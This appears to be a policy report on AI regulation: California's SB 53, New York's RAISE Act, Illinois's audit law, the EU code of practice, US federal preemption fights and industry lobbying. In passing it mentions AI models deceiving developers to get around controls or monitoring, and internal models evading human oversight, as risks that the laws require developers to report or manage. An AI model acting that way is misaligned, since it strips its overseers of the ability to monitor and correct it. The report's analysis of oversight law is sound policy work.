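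Green's remedy is stricter than Article 14. An agency would have to justify using an algorithm at all and show evidence that its planned oversight works, and the public could then review the decision. A company that quotes Green against Article 14 would therefore have to explain why it does not want his alternative. Eguiluz and colleagues, who support the AI Act, also warn that overseers without training or authority may be worse than no overseers.

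### When companies accept limits

The AI industry does not always seem to treat human control as an obstacle. In OpenAI's proposal of November 30, 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for AI companies to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and to raise each limit only after showing adequate safeguards. They said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026).

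The proposal is more than a statement of values, because it would restrict OpenAI's most valuable future products. It would also restrict OpenAI's competitors, so OpenAI would lose less than if it acted alone. It relies on an agreement among companies rather than a law. Brockman remains one of the largest donors to Leading the Future, which campaigns for light-touch regulation. OpenAI's leaders may sincerely fear losing control of a superhuman system while seeing little need for legal duties on present ones.

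The suggested measure is perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 10 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely words. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, offered to collaborate but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. A company could stay within the limit while making its models more powerful in other ways.

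In medicine, a company may accept human control because it could not otherwise operate. In October 2026, Utah began a pilot that lets an AI from Nolla Health prescribe acne treatments from a short list of creams and similar products. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews the decisions afterward until the 500th patient, and then checks a weekly sample (Becker's Hospital Review, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, 2026).

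Here oversight made the new product possible, and the company can reduce the cost of oversight by treating more patients. Whether the milestones are safe depends on how rare and how serious the errors are. If physicians find no serious errors among the first 100 patients, the true rate could still be as high as 3%, at the usual 95% confidence level. After 500 patients without one, it could still be as high as 0.6%. An error that affects one patient in 1,000 would have a 61% chance of not appearing among the first 500. That may be acceptable for acne cream, but a state that used the same milestones for heart medication would be taking a much larger risk.

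## What happened to transparency rules between proposal and law?

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on catastrophic risks from frontier models. All three laws rely mostly on transparency requirements, which are legal duties to publish or report information. Legislators in California and New York considered stronger rules, including outside audits and, in New York, a ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk, but neither state kept them. California's records show that legislators dropped audits to satisfy the bill's opponents. In New York, the evidence that companies caused the changes is weaker.

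### Why disclosure is a common compromise

A disclosure law places little burden on a large developer. In a letter to California legislators, Anthropic said SB 53 would formalize practices that it and many other developers already followed. The letter appears in the California Legislature's *Senate Third Reading* (2025), a staff analysis of the September 5 text that reprints arguments for and against the bill. Anthropic also argued that without a legal duty, competition could push developers to disclose less. A company that already publishes its safety practices therefore benefits when its rivals have to do the same.

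Disclosure rules also let the company decide when to release a model. Under SB 53, a developer writes its own safety framework and must then follow it. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chaired the committee handling the bill, said companies "will be defining their own safety protocols" (Bloomberg Law, *California Lawmakers Beef Up AI Safety Bill Over Tech Opposition*, 2025). Legislators get information they lack without having to decide how safe a model must be.

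Companies still resist some disclosure duties. The California Legislature's *Senate Third Reading* (2025) on the September 2 text includes a letter from the trade group Chamber of Progress, which argued that SB 53's reports could reveal business strategies and help attackers find a model's weaknesses. Much of the bargaining is therefore about definitions. The definition of an incident determines what a company must report, the thresholds determine which companies and models the law covers, and the trade-secret exemption determines how much anyone else can read.

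### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. In December, Governor Kathy Hochul proposed replacing the whole bill with text taken almost word for word from California's SB 53, City & State (2025) reported. She reportedly threatened a veto if the sponsors refused, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Hochul and the sponsors agreed on a version based on the California law, and City & State counted only a handful of changes that made it stronger. Hochul signed the act on December 19 and the amendments on March 27, 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027.

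The table compares two New York State Senate texts, the June *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) and the final text. Both measure a model's size by the number of computing operations used to train it.

| | Passed in June 2025 | Final law |
|---|---|---|
| Developers with full duties | Trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, and spent over $100 million on computing for such models | Trained, or began training, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, and had revenue above $500 million the previous year |
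| What they must publish | A safety and security protocol | A safety framework, plus a report on each new model that summarizes its risk assessments |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 72 hours, or 24 if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million, then $30 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Independent audits | None | None |
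| Ban on releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk | Yes | No |

The largest loss was the June text's ban on releasing a model, or using it internally, if that would create an unreasonable risk of "critical harm". Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, from a weapon of mass destruction or from crimes the model committed with no meaningful human intervention. The June text would also have let the attorney general ask a court to stop a violation, while the final law provides only for penalties. A large developer must register with a new state office before operating in New York, which requires giving contact details and ownership information and paying a share of the office's costs, but it does not have to provide evidence that a model is safe in order to register.

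The definition of an incident also became much narrower. The June version would have required developers to report the theft of a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, if the theft showed an increased risk of critical harm. The final law requires a report only if the theft results in death or injury. Officials might therefore not learn that a frontier model had been stolen before it was used to hurt anyone, when they would have the most time to act. One kind of incident must still be reported even if no one is hurt, which preserves some early warning about failures of human control. Developers must report a model that deceives them to get around controls or monitoring, if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk.

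Neither set of penalties is large for the richest companies. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic took in $1 million about every eight minutes and $30 million in less than four hours. The cut matters more to a company with $500 million in annual revenue, whose maximum first penalty fell from 2% of revenue to 0.2%. Smaller companies that train frontier models must also report incidents, but the penalties in the table apply only to large developers.

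Some parts of the final law are stricter than the June text. Large developers must, normally every three months, send the state a summary of any assessments of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models. The law covers disasters that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, while the June text set the minimum at 100. The new office can also write regulations and consider additional reporting duties.

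### California's SB 53

SB 53 would seem only to have become stronger if one compared the bill as introduced with the bill as signed. Senator Scott Wiener introduced it in January 2025 as a statement that the legislature intended to write safeguards. The February version, in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), replaced that statement with whistleblower protections and a plan for a public computing cluster. Legislators added transparency requirements for developers only later. In July, the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee added annual audits, starting in 2030 to give the small AI auditing industry time to grow.

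The most important cuts came in September. The middle column below comes from the legislature's analyses, and the last column comes mostly from the signed law, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025).

| | Introduced in January 2025 | Before the September 5 amendments | Signed on September 29 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue threshold for full duties | No duties | $100 million | $500 million |
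| What developers must publish | Nothing | A safety protocol and model reports, including risk assessments for internal models | A safety framework and model reports; summaries of internal risk assessments go confidentially to the state |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | None | 15 days, or 24 hours for an imminent threat | 15 days, or 24 hours for an imminent threat |
| Maximum penalty | None | $10 million | $1 million |
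| Independent audits | None | Annual, from 2030 | None |
| Ban on releasing dangerous models | None | None | None |

The legislature's analyses are inconsistent about when the revenue threshold changed, since the analysis of the September 2 text already gives it as $500 million. A company below the threshold still has to publish a shorter report if it uses more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model.

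Legislators also removed a requirement that developers disclose whether they could still shut down a model under their control during a critical incident. The requirement was in the September 2 text but is not in the signed law. It was much weaker than SB 1047, which would have required developers to keep the ability to shut models down. A developer could have answered in a sentence, so the cost of compliance doesn't convincingly explain the removal.

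Another amendment took away the attorney general's power to update which developers the law covers. The Department of Technology can now only recommend that the legislature make changes. A fixed computing threshold may become outdated because better training methods can produce a more capable model with less computing. A model trained with 9 × 10²⁵ operations needs no transparency report, even if it is more dangerous than an older model that needed one.

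### Who decides what is secret?

All three states let developers redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. Developers initially decide what qualifies. They must describe what type of information they removed and why, as far as they can without revealing the secret, and keep the full text for five years. Trade associations opposed even the requirement to explain redactions.

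The June version of the RAISE Act let companies hide trade secrets from the public, but not from the state. If the attorney general asked for a safety protocol, the developer could redact only what federal law required. The final law has no such limit on redactions, although the attorney general might still obtain the full text during a lawsuit. Legislators also dropped a duty to record safety tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them. A reader may therefore learn that a model passed a test for biological weapons risk without knowing whether the test was difficult.

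The states also exempt incident reports from public-records requests. New York's office will publish only anonymized, combined information about them, beginning in 2028. Secrecy may encourage companies to report candidly and prevent people from exploiting the weaknesses described in the reports, but it also makes it harder for researchers and voters to check whether companies report what they should.

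### Did companies cause the changes?

In the table below, "documented" means an official record connects a change to the bill's opponents. "Alleged" means participants or journalists have blamed industry pressure for a change. "Unknown" means the bill texts and published analyses do not establish a cause.

| Change | Link to industry | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53: audits removed | Documented | Committee staff wrote that this addressed opponents' concerns |
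| SB 53: revenue threshold raised | Documented | The same staff analysis lists it, but three trade associations disliked the threshold |
| SB 53: penalty cut and incidents narrowed | Unknown | Both came in the September amendments; trade associations still called the penalty excessive |
| SB 53: shutdown disclosure removed | Unknown | The legislature's analyses give no reason |
| RAISE Act: audits and whistleblower protections removed | Unknown | Both disappeared before the June vote |
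| RAISE Act: release ban removed, penalty cut and incidents narrowed | Alleged | A sponsor blamed pressure from large technology companies |

The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee explained that legislators had narrowed the bill "to address opposition concerns". That is good evidence of influence, but its explanation doesn't show which opponent obtained which change. It also doesn't prove regulatory capture, because critics would still have to show that dropping the audits harmed the public.

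In a joint letter on the September 5 text of SB 53, the California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade associations, TechNet and CCIA, thanked legislators for recent improvements. They also asked for more flexibility in the 15-day deadline and complained about the quarterly summaries of internal risks, but legislators kept both requirements. The groups wanted the law to cover dangerous models from small companies too. Large developers would have benefited if their smaller rivals had faced the same duties, so the $500 million threshold is evidence that large developers did not use SB 53 to block competition.

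Lobbying in New York is well documented. NetChoice and the American Innovators Network failed to stop the RAISE Act in the legislature, and industry groups then pressed Governor Hochul to reject it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tech Groups Ramp Up Lobbying With NY Gov. Hochul on AI Measure* (2025). Bloomberg Government's *Big Tech Spends Big on NY AI Regulation Lobbying* (2025) reports that Alphabet and Meta concentrated their New York lobbying on bills like the RAISE Act. The AI Alliance had called the bill "unworkable" in a June letter, quoted in *Parents call for New York governor to sign landmark AI safety bill*.

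Hochul then proposed removing key provisions that the industry opposed, according to Bloomberg Government's *NY’s Hochul Seeks Narrower AI Regulatory Bill Opposed by Tech* (2025). Assemblymember Alex Bores, a sponsor whom an AI super PAC was already attacking, blamed pressure from large technology companies, according to Fox News' *Dem state lawmakers blame Big Tech pressure*. The American Prospect reported that the investor Ron Conway had recently donated to Hochul and also supported that super PAC's network. The timing and the donation are consistent with industry influence, but neither establishes why Hochul acted. Her spokesperson declined to discuss the details with Transformer (*New York’s governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act into an SB 53 copycat*).

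Even if Hochul mainly wanted to match California's rules, companies could have influenced New York's law indirectly. California legislators had already made concessions to their bill's opponents, so copying SB 53 brought some of those concessions to New York.

An earlier New York State Senate draft required annual audits, but the version that passed in June did not, so Hochul's December proposal can't explain the change. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) makes a common error about the dates when it suggests that New York passed an audit requirement and then removed it after months of negotiations heavily influenced by industry. The earlier draft also protected whistleblowers and would have voided contracts that made customers take on a developer's liability under the act in exchange for access to its products.

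Companies may have influenced those early changes. Bores gave leading developers two drafts before introducing the bill, and Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch* quotes him as saying that some offered "very substantive engagement". The developers may have persuaded him that parts of the bill would not work, or he may have dropped the audits to win votes. Their comments on the drafts would help show which explanation is right.

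### The EU's code of practice

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI gives developers a voluntary way to show that they comply with the AI Act's rules on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Birhane and colleagues write that each stage of drafting diluted the code until protections for human rights became optional. The third draft, from March 2025, moved risks to fundamental rights onto a list that developers could choose to consider. "Optional" is somewhat too strong for the final code, published that July, because developers have to consider these rights when they look for risks. However, only four risks always require a full assessment: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation.

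Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that monitors lobbying in Brussels, alleged that developers had privileged access to the drafting of the code, including separate workshops with the experts in charge. The European Commission says independent experts wrote it with contributions from more than 1,000 participants. Both accounts can be true, because a process open to everyone can still give some participants more time with the drafters. Developers also had technical knowledge that the experts needed. The link between this access and the weaker treatment of human rights remains an allegation.

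Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the code, while xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign, which suggests that the final code still included requirements that at least one large developer did not want to accept.

### Illinois adds audits

Illinois went further than California and New York. Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on July 6, 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. It has the same revenue and computing thresholds as the other two states' laws, and the same 72-hour deadline and maximum penalties as New York's. But from January 1, 2028, large developers must also hire an independent auditor every year. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the audit requirement the most significant difference from the California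 and New York laws. SB 315 also protects whistleblowers, which New York's law does not.

Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's pay may not depend on the findings. The auditor can see unredacted documents, which partly solves the problem of trade secrets. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the auditor's report within 30 days of receiving it.

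Auditors check only whether a developer has followed the law's disclosure rules and its own framework, not whether its models are safe enough, so a company with an undemanding framework could pass easily. The company also chooses its auditor, who may want to be rehired the next year. The maximum penalty for skipping a first audit is $1 million, so a rich company would have more to fear from bad publicity than from the fine.

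Illinois's SB 315 passed the Senate by 52 votes to 5 and the House by 110 to 0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* reports that OpenAI endorsed the bill as one of the country's strongest laws of its kind. NYU Stern describes a "fierce tech lobby" against the bill that did not include OpenAI or Anthropic. This split probably made it easier for legislators to keep audits in the bill, since opponents could not claim to speak for all the leading developers.

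OpenAI's support is good evidence that a large developer can accept outside checks. But supporting the bill was not much of a sacrifice, because the audits were 18 months away when Pritzker signed it and Congress could override them before they begin.

### Are the final laws better than the drafts?

The strongest argument for the final laws is that officials can enforce them more easily. The June version of the RAISE Act did not define an "unreasonable risk", and experts disagree about how to measure the danger of a model that has not yet caused harm. A developer could have struggled to know whether a release was legal, and the attorney general could have struggled to prove a violation. Under the final version, the attorney general can compare what a company did with what it promised.

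Enforcing companies' promises can even work as a limited ban on dangerous releases. If a company's framework rules out releasing models above a certain level of risk, releasing one is a violation. But the company chooses the level, and it can change its framework as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Enforcement also gives companies a reason to make vague promises, because a promise of "appropriate" testing is harder to clearly break than a promise of 30 days of testing. New York reduces this problem by requiring companies to describe their practices "in detail", a phrase that California's equivalent clause lacks.

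Expert advice explains only some of the changes. Senator Scott Wiener's office presented SB 53 as carrying out the recommendations of experts whom Governor Gavin Newsom had convened after vetoing SB 1047. The experts did recommend transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protection. But committee staff had also described the audits as carrying out the group's advice on outside assessments, and the experts had warned against thresholds based on company size because small developers can build risky models. The September amendments therefore moved the bill away from the experts' advice on both outside assessments and company-size thresholds.

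Similar laws are easier for companies to follow, and Crowell & Moring argues that the three states have in effect created a national standard. San Francisco Public Press published the more critical view that lobbyists who had failed to get a single national law got "something almost as good". Illinois's audits weaken that criticism because they show a state can build on California's law without copying its limits.

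New York's sponsors also risked a veto if they refused to compromise. Suppose they valued the June version at 100, the final one at 40, and a veto at zero. Holding out would have made sense only if they thought the June version had more than a 40% chance of becoming law. The compromise may therefore have been the best law they could get, even if industry pressure on Hochul was the reason they could not get a stronger one.

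## Has the industry won a single, lighter federal rulebook in the United States?

By early December 2026, Congress had not passed a law overriding state AI laws, although the industry had repeatedly asked for one and spent record sums on lobbying, President Trump supported the idea, and Republicans controlled both chambers. Companies instead got an executive order targeting state laws and another year without binding federal duties.

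The industry's main argument is that a company selling the same model everywhere should not have to follow fifty sets of rules. The trade association CCIA counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025, of which 131 became law, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). CCIA's chief economist, Trevor Wagener, estimated that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. But $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, so nearly all of the saving depends on CCIA's assumptions about how much state laws slow adoption. The count of bills is also a poor measure of the burden on frontier developers, since only three states have passed laws on catastrophic risks from their models.

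According to a history by the Carnegie Endowment (2025), differences between state laws have not usually been enough to justify preemption. The industry must also form a national market, in which the savings from uniform rules outweigh the benefits of local choice. Frontier models probably meet that test, because a developer trains one model for the whole country. The case for preemption is weaker for rules on how a school or an employer uses AI.

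### Two failures in Congress

The first attempt was a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, which Republicans put in their 2025 tax and spending bill. The Center for American Progress (2025), a liberal think tank, explains that a moratorium, unlike preemption, only pauses states' authority, so Congress could have passed it without writing any rules of its own.

The choice of bill helped the moratorium's supporters because this kind of budget bill needs only a simple majority in the Senate. Senator Ted Cruz of Texas led the effort. Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, negotiated a shorter moratorium with him but then abandoned it, saying it did not do enough to protect children and artists. On July 1, 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium from the bill. Cruz also voted to remove it, so the margin overstates the earlier opposition.

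That autumn, Cruz and the House majority leader, Steve Scalise, tried to attach preemption to the defense bill. Congress passes one every year, so members often add measures that would struggle to pass alone. But outside the special budget process, preemption would probably need 60 votes in the Senate, as the Center for American Progress pointed out, and therefore support from some Democrats. State officials from both parties objected, according to Whitford (2025), in *Year-end AI law preemption push faces bipartisan opposition from states*. James Maroney, a Democratic state senator in Connecticut, said preemption without a federal standard would be "legislative malpractice".

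In early December, Scalise conceded that the defense bill was not the "best place" for the measure. Transformer's *Another preemption defeat shows the AI industry is fighting a losing battle* notes that neither attempt offered a meaningful federal standard in exchange. Senior Democrats told Courier Newsroom that they would make a national AI standard a priority if they won back the House.

### What can an executive order do to state laws?

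Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on December 11, 2025. An executive order directs federal agencies, but it can't repeal a state law. Alan Butler, who leads the privacy group EPIC, said the president "does not have the authority to 'eliminate' state laws". Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes how the order is meant to pressure states instead.

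The order directed the attorney general to create a task force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws in court. To win, the task force has to persuade a judge that a state law conflicts with the Constitution or an existing federal law. The order also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for federal broadband funds that do not go toward building networks. It is unclear whether any state has lost money this way.

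Colorado is the best evidence that the pressure worked. Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department both sued over the state's 2024 law on discrimination by AI systems. Before any court had ruled, legislators replaced the law with one based on giving people notice, and Governor Jared Polis signed it on May 14, 2026. EPIC said the new version removed "many important safety and testing requirements". But Polis had expressed doubts about the original law when he signed it, and legislators had already postponed it in 2025, so the lawsuits may have sped up a move away from the law that had already begun.

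Seven weeks after Colorado replaced its law, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) asked for comments on a proposed policy statement. In it, the FTC says that a law like Colorado's is "impliedly preempted" where it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme, meaning that federal law can override it without explicitly saying so. EPIC replied that the FTC has no power to preempt state law. An agency uses a policy statement to tell companies how it reads the law, so a judge could still reject the FTC's view.

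Other states kept legislating. Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act eight days after the order. Broadband Breakfast reports that CCIA asked Connecticut Governor Ned Lamont to veto a broad AI bill in May 2026, but he signed it. Illinois followed with its audit law in July. xAI asked a federal court to block a California law that makes developers disclose what is in their training data. The court refused, and xAI appealed, according to Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers*.

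### What the White House asked Congress to do

On March 20, 2026, the White House published recommendations for a federal law that would set a "minimally burdensome national standard". Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states* reports that the law would bar states from regulating AI development, which the White House called "an inherently interstate phenomenon". States could still enforce general laws against fraud and laws to protect children, decide where data centers may be built, and set rules for their own use of AI.

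These exceptions answered some of the objections that had defeated the moratorium, but they didn't satisfy EPIC, which called the framework "light on protection". CCIA's president, Matt Schruers, welcomed the framework's urgency but warned that an overly restrictive approach "may invite legal challenge". Nguyen reports in *Big Tech's last-ditch push for federal AI preemption before midterm elections* that technology lobbyists made a last push for preemption as the midterms approached, and that the White House tried to link it to child safety measures.

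### The bargain in the Great American AI Act

On June 4, 2026, three Republicans and three Democrats in the House released a 269-page draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, led the drafting. Unlike the 2025 proposals, the draft offered something in return for preemption.

The draft would bar states from enforcing, for three years, laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, though states could still regulate how people use them. In exchange, large frontier developers would have to publish safety frameworks, including how they manage the risk that a model used inside the company gets around human oversight. Violations could cost up to $1 million a day, Roll Call reports. The draft would also require audits twice a year, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill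 Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

Some of these duties were stricter than the state laws they would replace. Even Illinois requires only one audit a year. A violation lasting 30 days could cost $30 million under the draft, compared with a maximum of $1 million for a first violation in New York.

States would have lost other rules as well. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Trahan Obernolte AI Framework FAQ* (2026) listed California's training data law as one of them and criticized it for applying to startups as well as large developers. The draft would also have overridden part of a California law that makes popular AI services watermark the images, audio and video they generate, and a federal agency would have developed voluntary standards instead. The FAQ said the frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized", but Roll Call noted that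 the draft did not distinguish this from preemption. The law firm DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) also concluded that the draft could preempt all three.

Brad Carson, who leads the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) and the Public First network, called preemption a "generational mistake". He argued that the draft would turn the minimum set by state laws into a maximum, preventing states from responding to new harms. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised the draft's focus on catastrophic risk and loss of control, but said a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts". The legal research group LawAI called the draft the best federal attempt so far, but advised Congress not to pass it unless the preemption was narrowed.

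Industry groups and labor unions also opposed the draft bill, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026). Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) reported that the White House was skeptical of any approach that put strict requirements on companies. The draft's supporters wanted to avoid what Representative Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, called "a patchwork of fifty different state laws" that would help China. By June, though, the draft also included audits and daily fines, and many businesses thought ending the patchwork wasn't worth accepting them.

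### The FRONTIER Act

Obernolte and Trahan introduced a revised bill, the FRONTIER Act, in July. The table compares it with the June draft, using the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) for the newer version.

| | June draft | July bill |
|---|---|---|
| State rules it would override | Any that specifically regulate AI development | Those on catastrophic-risk transparency, audits and incident reporting for frontier AI |
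| How long | Three years | No end date in the summary |
| Developers with full framework duties | Revenue above $500 million | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development over three years |
| Audits | Twice a year | Annual; the largest developers also need continuous outside assessment |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million a day | $1 million per violation per day, or $10 million for defying an emergency order |

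The spending test would cover a company that invests billions before it earns much revenue, which the revenue thresholds in state laws can miss. Developers would also have to report the theft of a model's weights even if nobody was hurt, which New York does not require.

Under the July bill, outside organizations licensed by the government would check compliance, as Illinois's auditors do, and also judge whether the largest developers' precautions are good enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. If they found an imminent catastrophic risk, they would have to tell the commerce secretary within 72 hours. The secretary could then suspend the model, for 45 days on a preliminary finding or 90 days on a final one, and the developer could demand a quick hearing. Anthropic's leaked draft would have made the government go to court before suspending a model. But the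 July bill also protects developers by barring any other federal official from restricting a frontier model on these grounds.

In a statement reprinted by Capitol Releases, Nat Purser of AVERI, a group that promotes AI auditing, called the FRONTIER Act the strongest AI safety proposal to date. ARI objected in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* that the bill still overrode state safeguards and gave whistleblowers no way to report violations. CCIA was not among the nine organizations whose praise Trahan's office published.

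The House referred the bill to two committees on July 23, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists no action after that. By late September, the only AI measure Congress seemed at all likely to pass before the election was a weak one on electricity costs, according to News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026).

### What will a Democratic Congress change?

On November 19, after Democrats had won both chambers, Trahan published a summary of an updated bill that would set only a federal minimum. If the federal deadline for reporting an incident were 72 hours, a state could keep a 24-hour deadline but not a 15-day one. The Clean Air Act similarly lets states adopt stronger protections than the federal ones.

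A floor would help companies very little, because they would still have to follow the strictest state. It could also lead to lawsuits over which laws are "more protective". For example, a state might have a shorter deadline than the federal law but a narrower definition of an incident. Trahan had not released the full text by the end of November.

Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, expects Congress to go further in the first months of 2027 by requiring testing and government approval of the most powerful models. The day after the election, he thought Democrats might hold 56 Senate seats and as many as 261 in the House. They would then need only four Republican senators to reach 60 votes.

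Overriding a veto would be much harder, because with those numbers it would take the votes of 11 Republican senators and 29 Republican representatives. The outcome may therefore depend on whether Trump signs. Hashim thinks Trump might sign, because he may blame his advisers for the defeat and because AI companies are softening their opposition. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) instead expects the threat of a veto to favor a lighter law.

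Years of anger at social media companies never produced meaningful regulation from Congress, as the journalist Casey Newton points out (Newsroom America, *Democrats Win AI Mandate in Midterms*, 2026). The Carnegie Endowment found that major preemption laws have usually been bipartisan and have rarely covered a whole policy area. Any federal AI law would therefore probably leave many state laws in place. Even without a new law, Democrats will be able to use investigations and spending negotiations against the administration (Franzen, *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means*, 2026). They could try to cut off money for the task force that sues states.

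### Why did the industry fall short?

The Senate's 60-vote requirement helps explain why preemption failed in the defense bill, but not why it had failed earlier in the tax bill, which needed only a simple majority when Republicans had 53 seats. Whittaker's *Tech Policy 2026 Look Ahead* describes preemption as the party's biggest internal divide on technology. Republican-led states were writing their own rules, their governors defended those rules against the White House, and many of their members of Congress did not want to override them.

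Opposition from state officials is probably the best single explanation. Officials in both parties lose authority under almost any version of preemption, whatever they think of AI. They are also the kind of small, organized group that Olson expected to defend its interests well. The public doesn't have to organize against a preemption bill if governors and state legislators are already fighting it.

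Child safety seems to have mattered most in July 2025, when it gave Blackburn a reason to abandon the compromise. It explains less of what happened after March 2026, because the White House and the House sponsors promised to preserve state laws protecting children and still did not get a bill passed.

Divisions among companies also became more important over time. Anthropic opposed the moratorium, but one developer's objection can't explain a 99–1 vote. In 2026 the dispute was about which federal duties should accompany preemption, and companies disagreed with one another on this as well as with safety groups.

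Public opinion is harder to assess. Schneier on Security's *As the US Midterms Approach, AI Is Going to Emerge* (2026) argued that Trump's order defied voters in both red and blue states. Yet voters ranked AI well below most other issues, so few legislators had reason to fear losing their seats over preemption alone. The public's views may only have made it easier for legislators to side with governors against lobbyists.

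The industry did better with the president, who could act by executive order without a vote in Congress. His AI adviser at the time, David Sacks, was already critical of state regulation, so the administration may have needed little encouragement, and the order does not prove that companies persuaded him. The order is less valuable to companies than a statute, since the next president can revoke it.

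Delay has also benefited them. Suppose, using invented figures, that complying with state laws costs a large developer $10 million a year and that the July bill would raise this to $40 million. Each year without a federal law would then save the developer $30 million, about ten times what Anthropic spent on federal lobbying in 2025. The actual state laws are fairly light. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* found that the strictest state proposals failed and that those that became law were modest and mirrored industry practice. A company can therefore sincerely want a single rulebook and still prefer the present arrangement to the one Congress is offering.

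But waiting has also weakened the industry's bargaining position. In 2025, its allies asked for ten years without state AI laws and offered no federal standard in return. By June 2026, the industry would have had to accept audits and daily fines to get three years of preemption, and by November the leading House bill no longer included a commitment to override stricter state laws. New York's and Illinois's frontier laws take effect just before the new Congress meets, so companies that want to replace them will be asking legislators to remove protections already in force.

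## Would more autonomous AI give its owners more political power?

Developers are building AI systems that carry out long tasks with little human direction, and some aim to automate most paid work. If they succeed, the owners of these systems could gain political power in four ways. They could earn more, governments could come to depend on them, workers and taxpayers could lose bargaining power, and lobbying could become cheaper. There are data on revenue, share prices and persuasion, but the claims about workers and taxpayers are forecasts, based mainly on a comparison with countries that depend on oil revenue.

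### Would a few companies collect most of the gains?

Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market concentration implications of foundation models*, argue that the market for the most capable models tends toward natural monopoly, in which one company can serve all customers more cheaply than several could. Training a model is very expensive, while running it for one more customer costs little. Suppose training costs $10 billion and serving a customer costs $10. A company with 100 million customers would spend an average of $110 per customer, and one with 500 million would spend $30. A new rival that starts small couldn't match the larger company's price. Vipra and Korinek expected much stronger competition among less capable models, including those that anyone can download.

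No company has monopolized frontier AI so far. Vipra and Korinek described OpenAI as the clear leader in mid-2023. In November 2026, the testing company Artificial Analysis ranked an Anthropic model first, an OpenAI model second and a Google model third. It also found that Google's model matched Anthropic's as a coding agent at about half the cost per task (*Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon*). This is closer to the other outcome Vipra and Korinek considered possible, a few leading producers. Rankings measure ability rather than sales, so they are only indirect evidence about market power.

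Revenue is also a poor guide to profit. Anthropic's quarterly revenue rose from $1.4 billion to $17 billion in a year, but the company had an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter of 2026. Fortune reported in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026) that the company mainly blamed expensive short-term computing contracts. Much of what customers pay for AI therefore goes to computing suppliers. A company that loses money can still take part in politics, since its lobbying budget is tiny and investors can pay for it.

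If AI replaces workers, much more money would be at stake. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) reports that workers have received about 60% of US national output for over a century. Economists disagree about how much of that would move to the owners of capital. *The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) cites a model by the economists Korinek and Suh in which wages collapse as machines take over the remaining tasks, even though total output keeps growing. If some tasks continue to need people, wages in the model fall sharply but later recover.

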